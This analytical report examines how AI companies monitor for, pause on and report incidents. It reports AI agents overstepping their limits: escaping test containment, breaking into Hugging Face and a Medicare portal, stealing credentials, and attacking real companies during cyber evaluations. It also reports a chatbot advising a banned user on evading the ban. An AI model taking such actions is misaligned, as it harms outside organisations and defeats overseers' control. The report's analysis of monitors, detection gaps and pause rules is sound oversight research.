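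Under the most important rule, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they receive a page and can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. This new rule makes pausing the default. In June, staff seem to have looked for a reason to stop and continued when they found none that convinced them.

If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a pause comes an hour after the first sign. On 19 July, a pause an hour after the alert would have come 100 minutes before the agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets. The pause might have failed if staff could not tell which runs to pause, so OpenAI is also building tools that can halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task. It is working on a mechanism that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page.

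Responders should call an alert a false positive only if the activity it reported did not happen or somebody had permitted it. The alert of 27 June was accurate. Something was scanning the network, and responders knew what it was. A responder who takes "false positive" to mean "we know the cause" could close the same alert within 30 minutes and let the test continue.

A planned protocol would reduce this ambiguity by listing behavior that requires escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. The message board would clearly have required escalation. The protocol is also meant to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, inform affected parties and approve a restart. In August, OpenAI said it had yet to define these decision rights.

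Deciding who can approve a restart deserves as much care as deciding who can order a pause. On 7 July, the evaluations resumed once the known flaw in the server had been repaired. Someone clearly responsible for the restart might have asked why the agents had attacked the server and whether they would do so again.

### What a needless pause costs, and a late one

Pausing by default will interrupt harmless work, so it needs some justification. Suppose a pause costs C whether or not the alert is real, and waiting causes additional harm H if it is. With p for the probability that the alert is real, pausing is better when

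p × H > C, or p > C / H.

If waiting during a real incident would do 100 times as much harm as pausing, staff should pause whenever the probability of a real incident is above 1%. For alerts at that threshold, 99 pauses in 100 would be needless. Pausing this often may look like bad judgement to colleagues who see only the interruptions, even though it is the better policy.

Security evaluations stopped for about two days after the takeover of the package server, so a similar pause on 27 June would have delayed testing by roughly two days. Responding late disrupted OpenAI's work far more. It rebuilt part of its infrastructure, withdrew the model mainly responsible and, in its own words, imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in August the company also paused reinforcement learning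 for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

If only the two days and the two weeks are compared, a pause in June would have been worthwhile at any probability above one in seven. The threshold should be lower, because this comparison leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and treats pausing one test as equal to pausing much larger training runs. However, OpenAI took some of its August measures because of its next model's capabilities, so the incident did not cause the whole two weeks, which would raise the threshold.

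The calculation also assumes that pausing prevents the harm. The evaluations stopped in early July, but the intrusion followed four days after they resumed. If only half of all pauses lead to the right fix, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles, to two in seven in this example. A pause only delays the harm unless staff use it to find out what the agents were trying to do and how far they got.

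Frequent needless pauses also undermine the default of pausing, though less visibly. Suppose a team receives ten pages a week, clears eight within 30 minutes and pauses for four hours after each of the other two. It would lose eight hours a week, which most research groups could probably tolerate. With 100 pages a week and the same proportions, it would lose 80 hours. Long before that, people would feel pressure to call doubtful flags false positives before the half-hour ran out, and they would stop following the default in practice. Pausing by default therefore requires a monitor with fairly high precision, at least for the alerts that page people.

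A company can also freeze one test, or cut its network access, while responders read the transcripts. This disrupts much less work than stopping all research. A frozen run can usually continue from where it stopped, but Hugging Face could not take back the private data that agents had copied to public places.

### The September test

An incident soon tested the new rules. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) is an agency report on OpenAI's account. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot outside OpenAI. It first tried a question about the capital of France, and when that worked, it sent 18 more.

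According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't. Business Standard reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

A fair comparison with July should measure time from when agents reached the internet in each case. In July, that was at 00:06 on the 8th.

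| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access to alert | 11 days 12 hours | Up to 15 minutes |
| Alert to a person's acknowledgement | Not published | 3 minutes |
| Alert to stopping the run | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 2 hours 30 minutes |

Detection improved greatly. This somewhat supports OpenAI's claim about July, since the monitor caught a new method that it can't have learned from that incident. But it is only one case, and a much simpler one with a single agent.

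The decision to stop improved far less. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule, as the expected shutdown suggests, staff should have paused the run within half an hour unless they had shown the alert to be a false positive. They paused it about two hours after that deadline. The alert was correct, so investigating it could not have justified letting the run continue, and staff seem to have been unsure about the procedure.

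The automatic shutdown may have made people slower to respond. When staff expect software to stop a run, they may assume that a run that continues has passed the software's checks. Suppose the software works in 90% of cases and people stop the run in time in 90% of cases. If these are independent, at least one of them works 99% of the time. But if people wait for the software, they fail whenever it does, and the figure falls to 90%. Responders should therefore check that the run has stopped and, if it hasn't, stop it themselves. Regular drills with planted alerts would test both the software and the people.

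OpenAI responded to a later incident much more cautiously than it had acted before the Hugging Face intrusion. Within a week it had paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, although it considered the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. OpenAI had argued that the run was safe because the model could not reach the live internet and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the access, but OpenAI considered the failure of the first assumption enough reason to stop.

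OpenAI also set stricter conditions for resuming. The pause was still in force on 27 September, and the company said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further attacks on its own controls. In July, agents had found another way to the internet within about a day of the restart. Attacking the repaired system first gives OpenAI a chance to find such a route before its agents do.

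## Telling people outside the company

Pausing a run or banning an account stops only what the company controls. A banned user may still be dangerous, and an organisation whose passwords an agent has copied remains exposed after the agent stops. Someone outside the company then has to act, and they can't until they hear about the problem.

The company should tell whoever can still limit the harm. Police and emergency services can reach a person in danger, parents can look after a child, and an organisation can replace stolen passwords and search its own logs. A regulator can rarely undo the damage, but it can warn others who face the same risk. The evidence needed also differs, because a stolen password is a fact that the company can pass on at once, whereas reporting a user to the police usually means predicting what that person will do.

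### A ban without a referral

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

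On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. In Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), the company confirms that it had flagged her activity, banned her and considered a referral.

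The flag was between 225 and 254 days old on the day of the attack, depending on when in June it was raised. Faster detection would have added little to that lead time. The system flagged the account, and the people who read the flag were worried enough to argue about it. The warning got no further than the last step, when staff applied the company's rule for telling the police.

That rule required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Based on public information, OpenAI may have read the rule correctly, since an attack eight months away is not imminent and someone who describes violence may be writing fiction.

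But a test of imminence works poorly when a company bans an account. The company usually gets no more evidence after the ban, so it can't wait for clearer signs of a plan as it could if it kept watching the account. Staff who choose a ban should therefore decide whether to make a referral as if they will learn nothing more.

In this case OpenAI could have learned more, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company discovered it only after the police had published her name. In September 2026 an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had given her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). If so, the conversations contained a second warning sign, since a banned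 user was asking how to get back in.

OpenAI changed its practice within weeks of the attack. Its vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would set up a direct contact with Canadian police and improve its detection of users who return after a ban. She also wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The letter still uses the phrase "an imminent and credible risk" for the conversations at issue, so the change seems to be mainly in how staff apply those words.

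O'Leary's statement is also easy to make now that everyone knows what the user did. It would be much more informative if we knew how many other accounts the new practice would have sent to the police in the same months. If the number is 20, the old practice was badly wrong, but if it is 20,000, the police might not have got to this account in time.

### Scores that nobody acted on

In the second case, the danger was to the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the company's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, according to *Objection*, the newsletter of Orlins, a New York public defender who campaigns on the issue.

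These figures are allegations. A score of 90% is most likely the classifier's estimate of the chance that a message concerns self-harm, not the chance of a suicide attempt. A student's essay on the subject might score as high. But if the complaint is right, a rule that sent an account for human review after, say, the fifth such message would have led someone to read the conversations.

Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Raine's death and blames misuse of the product. The company argues that Raine broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. The full logs are sealed. According to Orlins, OpenAI also points out that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he got past its safeguards by claiming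 to be building a character for a story.

Whether or not these arguments succeed in court, they don't explain why OpenAI told no one outside the company. Monitoring is partly meant to find breaches of the terms of service. And if ChatGPT recommended crisis resources more than 100 times, software detected a possible danger more than 100 times, which is close to what the complaint alleges.

The litigation has since grown beyond one family. In April 2026 a federal judge let another suit go ahead. It concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* adds that a parallel suit in a California state court had been consolidated with a dozen others against OpenAI. The federal ruling dealt with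 whether the two suits could run side by side, not whether a company must warn anyone.

In a newer lawsuit against OpenAI, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that on 30 March 2026, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. His mother says she was asleep in the same house.

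When a child is at risk of suicide, parents are the obvious people to tell, and 23 days would have been ample time. But relatives are not always a safe choice. Adams was the person in danger, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and half-brother. A message to the family might have warned them or set off a confrontation. Some children are in distress because of their parents. Someone trained in such cases therefore needs to choose the recipient, rather than software that automatically emails a registered parent.

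### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI gave two reasons for keeping referrals rare. Police who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and their family, and handing over private conversations raises privacy concerns. Both costs fall mainly on people who were never going to hurt anyone. Let p be the probability that a user will seriously harm someone, q the chance that a referral prevents it, H the harm and W the harm that a wrongful police contact does. A referral is then worthwhile when

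p × q × H > (1 − p) × W.

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful contact, and the police prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about. Referring someone is then justified if the probability of an attack is above about 1%. Of every 100 people at that threshold, 99 would have harmed nobody. If the police can prevent only one attack in a hundred, the threshold rises to about 9%. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report. The company doesn't control that, but it can improve it by sending a clear summary to a named contact.

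The police may also hold information that the company lacks. Castanet reports that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns, and the game platform Roblox had hosted her simulation of a shopping-mall massacre. Each fact alone is true of many people who never become violent. As with weak flags from one agent run, the facts would have been far more alarming together, but nobody had all of them before the attack.

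The company is certain to make mistakes at this scale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans, more than one in ten of those appealed (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these bans probably have nothing to do with violence, so the rate doesn't carry over to police referrals. But a banned user learns of the decision and can contest it, whereas someone whose conversations go to the police may not find out until officers arrive.

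A looser rule may also change what people write. Suppose it lets a company refer 60% of the dangerous users who confide in the chatbot, up from 30%. If half of the dangerous users stop confiding, the company is back to referring 30% of all of them. People who were only in distress may stop confiding too, and would then no longer see the crisis resources. We can only guess how strong this effect is for chatbots, and it is probably weaker for users who don't know the rule. This risk is a reason to prefer a narrow, published rule to a vague threat of surveillance.

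At present each company strikes this balance for itself. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa, argues that Canada's parliament has failed to set a clear legal framework for what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A legal standard would at least mean that employees don't have to devise their own in a hurry. But it could also lead companies to report far too many cases if they are penalized for missing a danger but not for reporting someone wrongly.

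### How referrals move the queue

Each case a company refers outside adds to the recipient's queue. The most regular referrals go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. US law requires online services to report such material when they find it. This rule is easier to apply than OpenAI's because the image itself is illegal and nobody has to predict what the user will do.

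Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports from January to June 2026.

| Type of report | Reports | Share | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with known images | 12,614 | 84% | 70 |
| New images found by a classifier | 2,018 | 13% | 11 |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% | 1 |
| Not assigned to a type | 254 | 2% | 1 |
| All | 15,079 | 100% | 83 |

The first type relies on hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. These reports are numerous but fairly reliable. A classifier for new images can mistake an innocent family photo for abuse. If one in ten of its reports were mistaken, about 200 people would have been wrongly reported in six months.

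The rarest type includes the most urgent cases. At ten minutes per report, reading everything Anthropic sent would take about 2,500 hours, or two to three people working full time for half a year. Reading the 193 reports about grooming, trafficking and imminent risk would take 32 hours. If the receiver opened reports in order of arrival, each of these would wait behind dozens of reports of known images, and Anthropic is only one of many companies that report. The sender can help by marking the urgent reports and explaining why they are urgent. This works only while senders use the mark sparingly, as with severity marks inside a company.

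More reports can therefore make the whole system slower to protect people. A company that refers every doubtful case clears its own backlog and can truthfully say that it told the authorities, but the cases then wait at an organisation with fewer staff and less context.

### The Medicare breach

A recipient can be slow to deal with even a single message. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI had an agent look up government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The agent was an internal research model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). When it couldn't find the published figures, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and ran commands there.

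Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it in August, when it searched old training and evaluation runs after the intrusion at Hugging Face. It then took about four weeks to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates in the table come from that account and are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June.

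| Step | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff there first read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

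Press reports usually give the delay before the notice as 84 days, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Even if both dates are put in the same time zone, about two-thirds of the delay came before the breach was detected. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew which organisation its agent had entered.

The email went to an inbox where members of the public report security weaknesses, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. It described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. This was true, but it made a company's report of a break-in by its own agent look like the tips such an inbox usually receives, so staff first checked whether the weakness was real. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, so a phone call might have saved days. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce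 mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email, so the company had a contact in Canberra.

The content of a first notice may also need correcting. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to EconoTimes, the company later said the model had obtained credentials and internal files. If both reports are accurate, an agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change passwords. A company should state in its first notice what it has not yet checked, and send a second notice when its findings change.

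The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor", and neither OpenAI nor the government found that the agent had reached patient records. Reporting played no part in keeping the harm small. If the agent had copied patients' files or left a way back in, the same 83 days would have passed before anyone in Australia could respond.

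OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but did not publish the findings behind them. The tabled documents therefore remain the best public evidence of what went wrong.

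One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The prime minister presented this as a decision to make reporting mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, so until then a company in OpenAI's position would still choose when to report an incident.

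### When the reporting clock starts

OpenAI had used that discretion before. In early September it confirmed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) reports claims by unnamed employees that they had known about the takeover for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

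OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. It made this statement on 5 September and also promised a framework for such reports, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks, and a company doesn't need an industry standard to tell an organisation that an agent has broken into its server.

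Some laws and codes set deadlines. The last column of the table shows how each deadline would apply to the dates of the Medicare case, on the generous assumption that the rule covered the case and that the time limit ran from 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Report due, in days after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | No fixed day |
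| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days by type of harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The company learns that its model was involved | 59 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident | 69 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The company learns of the incident | 57 |

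In this case, the strictest fixed deadline would have brought the report forward by only 12 days compared with the most lenient. Even a duty to report within the hour would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. When each of the three fixed deadlines starts depends on what the company knows, and none limits how long the company may take to find out.

A deadline counted from discovery can treat companies oddly. A company that discovers a breach after 54 days and reports it on day 57 meets a 72-hour deadline. One that discovers a breach within an hour but reports it on day four misses the deadline, even though the victim heard 53 days sooner. The easiest way to comply is never to search old transcripts, because the clock then never starts. OpenAI was right to search its past runs, but the search exposed it to criticism in Australia.

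The 72-hour clock can't start at the event, because nobody can report what they don't know. Regulators could instead require each report to give three dates: when the event happened, when a check first flagged it and when a person judged the flag. The law also needs to specify which date counts as discovery. If only a person's judgement counts, a flag can wait in the queue for a month before the 72 hours start.

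Protecting companies that report promptly would give them less reason to avoid looking for problems. The Australian review recommends exploring such protection, including for near misses. It also recommends that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm. The two proposals conflict unless the protection is clear, because a company that might be prosecuted over what it finds has a strong reason to search less.

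Another gap is that the reports go to the EU's AI Office or to a state agency. A company could file on time under any of these rules and never tell the organisation its agent had broken into. That organisation is the one that can change the passwords, so it should be told before the regulators, ideally on the day the company identifies it.

The rules may also not cover some of the agents most likely to cause an incident, because Article 55 applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, as The Next Web points out. OpenAI says an internal research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the Medicare agent was an internal model too.

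California's law, by contrast, applies to companies that train very large models, whether or not they release them. But its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably exclude a break-in that exposed some internal files and harmed nobody. The European rule could therefore miss the Medicare breach because of the model involved, and California's could miss it because the breach did too little harm. A duty to report whenever a company's agent entered someone else's system without permission would avoid both problems. It would also be simple to apply, because staff would only need to establish whose system it was and whether the owner had agreed.

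## Measuring the lag and finding what was missed

The dates of a single incident show where its handling was delayed. To learn whether its monitoring as a whole is fast enough, a company needs those dates for every case it found and an estimate of how many it missed. The estimate takes far more work, but without it a company can publish excellent response times while missing most incidents.

### Timing each step

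A useful case record contains at least six times, all in the same time zone:

- the first concerning action
- the first flag
- the moment a reviewer opened the flag
- the reviewer's verdict
- the first step that limited the harm
- the moment the last affected run, account or password stopped working

The gap between the first two times is the detection lag. The next two gaps separate the review lag into waiting and reading, because extra reviewers shorten only the waiting. The last two times give two response lags, one measured to the first stop and one to the last.

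Someone usually has to read back from the flagged step to find and record when the first concerning action happened. If the company measures the lag from the flagged step instead, and a monitor flags an agent's tenth theft within a minute, the recorded lag is one minute even though the monitor missed the first nine.

A few very slow cases can dominate an average but don't show up in a median, so it is better to report the median together with the time that the slowest tenth of cases exceeded, separately for each level of severity. Suppose that in one month 950 ordinary flags each get a verdict within 20 minutes, but 50 severe ones wait two days for a specialist. Across all 1,000 flags, the median and the time that the slowest tenth exceeded are both at most 20 minutes, and they would be the same if the severe flags waited two months.

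The company should take each case's severity from the final verdict rather than the detector's mark, because severe cases that the detector marked as ordinary are the most likely to have waited. If a year has only ten severe cases, the slowest tenth is one case, so the company might as well list all ten.

Measurements of review time should include flags that are still waiting. If reviewers closed 60 flags within an hour and another 40 have been waiting for a week, the slowest tenth of the closed flags took at most an hour, but the slowest tenth of all 100 will take more than a week. Medical researchers handle the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They count those patients' survival time so far as a minimum, and a company can do the same with the time its open flags have waited.

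### Why recorded lags flatter the system

An open flag has a starting time, but an event that no check or person has noticed has no recorded lag, so it is missing from every average.

| Time to the first flag | Events |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 |
| 12 hours | 20 |
| 10 days | 10 |
| Never flagged | 30 |

The company knows about 70 of the 100 events. For those 70, the median lag is 30 minutes and the average is 38 hours. For all 100, the median is 12 hours, and the slowest tenth have no measured lag because nobody found them.

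If the monitor gets worse and stops catching the ten slow cases, the average lag falls from 38 hours to about four, even though the company misses 40 events instead of 30. A manager who is paid to reduce the average would therefore benefit from worse monitoring.

Recent periods also look better than they are. An event from last week can't yet have a lag of three months, so detection will seem faster in the latest quarter than it did last year. The company can correct for this by measuring the share of events found within a fixed time, such as 30 days, and leaving out events more recent than that.

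In the example, the monitor flagged 40% of the 100 events within an hour, 60% within a day and 70% within 30 days. These percentages would not improve if the monitor missed the events it now flags slowly. But calculating them requires the total number of events, which a real company has to estimate.

### Planting known cases

A company can measure its review delay and miss rate by writing concerning transcripts itself and planting them in its ordinary traffic. It times each one until a person decides what to do about it, and because it knows how many it planted, it can count the ones nobody finds. Someone outside the review team has to keep the list of planted transcripts and intercept the final decision on each, so that a fake conversation about suicide doesn't send the police looking for a person who doesn't exist.

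Planted cases were recommended earlier as a way to test whether a detector is running. They can also be used to measure the lag, but only if the company follows each case to the end. The numbers below are an invented example with 50 planted cases.

| Step | Cases that got this far | Median time since planting |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the case | 45 | 20 minutes |
| The second-stage filter keeps it | 30 | 25 minutes |
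| A reviewer opens it | 28 | 9 hours |
| The reviewer judges it real | 24 | 9.5 hours |
| Someone stops the run or suspends the account | 23 | 11 hours |

A company that published only the top row would report a recall of 90% and a lag of 20 minutes. For the whole chain, the figures are 46% and 11 hours. Most of the losses occur at the filter and most of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer, so a faster monitor would barely improve either figure. Fifty cases are enough to show this, but they give only a rough estimate of recall, because 23 out of 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 33% to 60%.

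The result depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real ones. Staff tend to plant what they have already thought of, which is also what they built the monitor to catch. If the cases share a telltale feature, such as a recurring invented company name, reviewers will learn to spot them and the test will measure reviewers at their most careful.

Real incidents make better test cases than synthetic attacks. Anthropic's new monitors had 91% recall on synthetic attacks, but when Anthropic ran them on the incidents from its cybersecurity tests, it found that they would have missed the worst one. Once developers have adjusted a monitor to catch a particular incident, success on the same transcript shows little about whether it will catch the next one.

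### Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts

Reviewers who read a random sample of unflagged transcripts may find a kind of misbehavior that nobody thought to plant, but they have to read many transcripts to show that misbehavior is rare. If they find nothing concerning in n transcripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all unflagged transcripts are concerning. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is 0.1%.

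Among 10 million transcripts a day, 0.1% is 10,000. The check in the running example misses ten concerning transcripts a day, but a clean sample of 3,000 can't distinguish it from a check that misses 10,000. Reading that sample takes 500 hours at ten minutes per transcript. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten, people would have to read about 2.6 million of that day's transcripts.

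The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every concerning transcript they read. If they miss 30% of them, as people did with rare targets in the search experiments, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.14%.

A random sample is still a good way to find common problems that have no category yet. If agents do something undesirable in one session in 500, a sample of 3,000 will include six such sessions on average, and the chance that it includes none is about 0.25%.

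Reading the transcripts that the detector almost flagged helps find rare problems. Suppose five of the ten missed transcripts are among the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold. Reading 3,000 of those gives an 83% chance of finding at least one, compared with 0.3% for 3,000 drawn from all the day's traffic. The other five may have received very low scores because the detector doesn't detect that kind of harm at all. Only a sample of all the day's traffic could include them, so some of the review hours should go to that.

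### Comparing two detectors

A cheaper estimate is possible when two detectors have searched the same transcripts independently. Suppose detector A finds 60 real cases, detector B finds 20, and 15 of these are the same. A found 15 of B's 20 cases, so its recall is about 75%. If 60 cases are 75% of the total, the total is

60 × 20 / 15 = 80.

Together, the two detectors found 65 different cases (60 + 20 − 15), so both missed about 15. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

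The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. A result of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true recall of about 53% to 89%. That range puts the total between 68 and 113, and the number that both detectors missed between 3 and 48.

Detectors that find the same easy cases cause a larger error, because their results overlap more than those of independent detectors would. Suppose there are 50 further cases too subtle for either detector to find. The counts are still 60, 20 and 15, and the estimate is still 80, but the true total is 130. The estimate can also be too high. If A mostly detects fraud and B mostly detects hacking, they may share only five cases, and the same formula gives 240.

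OpenAI's statement that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported is a comparison of this kind, with the employees as the second detector. Taken literally, it gives an estimate of zero missed cases, because a monitor that found every case the employees found would have an estimated recall of 100%. OpenAI rightly does not draw that conclusion, since a sound estimate would require several more facts.

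If a monitor caught everything employees reported, that could be strong evidence of high recall or almost none, depending partly on the number of reports. With three reports, a monitor with a recall of only 37% would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. The recall that gives the same chance is 74% with ten reports and 95% with 60.

It would also help to know how many of the monitor's confirmed cases employees had reported. If the monitor found 100 real problems and employees had reported five of them, employees would be noticing about one problem in 20, which would strongly support GovAI's objection that they may notice only the obvious ones. Neither count would include an agent that hid its actions from its user.

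The statement also leaves out timing. A monitor that flags a session two days after an employee complained about it still counts as having caught the problem, even though the flag came too late to help. For each case that both the monitor and an employee flagged, OpenAI could publish which flag came first and by how long.

### Rescanning old transcripts

Stored transcripts also let a company look for incidents it missed earlier, which is how Anthropic found its own unauthorised intrusions in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began to search its past cybersecurity evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It searched 141,006 runs and had identified three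 incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, and on 30 July it told the public.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The table includes the fourth incident, which this first search missed.

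| Model | What it did to real systems | Runs | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | 4 | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | 1 | July |
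| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that it was real | 1 | July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and viewed one person's personal information | 1 | August |

The earliest of the three incidents found in July happened in April, so its detection lag was between 84 and 113 days. The search took about one of those days, and the same search could have found the incident in May. For most evaluations, Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample, after the fact, and until OpenAI's announcement, nobody seems to have asked whether the supposedly sealed tests were reaching the internet.

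Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, when it had only seen transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and confirmed the incidents a day later. Measured from that judgement, the response lag was about minus one day. A case record should allow negative values, because a company should want its staff to stop work on suspicion.

Detection by outsiders helped little. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public software repository automatically removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour, far faster than anything on Anthropic's side, but the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. Complaints from victims are therefore a very poor backup to a company's own monitoring, and their absence isn't a sign that the company's agents have done no harm.

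#### What the first search missed

The search covered 141,006 runs but left out the transcripts that contained the January incident, so reading the covered runs more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. An inventory of traffic sources is a safer starting point for such a search than a belief about which tests had internet access.

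The January incident had a detection lag of between 182 and 242 days. On 30 July, the longest lag Anthropic knew of for such incidents was less than four months. By September it was more than six, although detection had not become slower. The cases with the longest lags are generally the last to enter the statistics, so a company that rescans its records will make its averages look worse. Publishing the cases found by rescans separately from those found by routine monitoring would be fairer.

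SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes what a monitor could have noticed in the January run. Claude had accidentally made its fictional target unreachable by giving another machine the same network address. It tried and failed eight times to end the task, then looked for another way to finish. It considered that the machine it attacked might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. A monitor looking for signs that the agent knew it was doing wrong would have found very little evidence. Eight failed attempts to end the task, or a connection to a public address, would have been much clearer signals.

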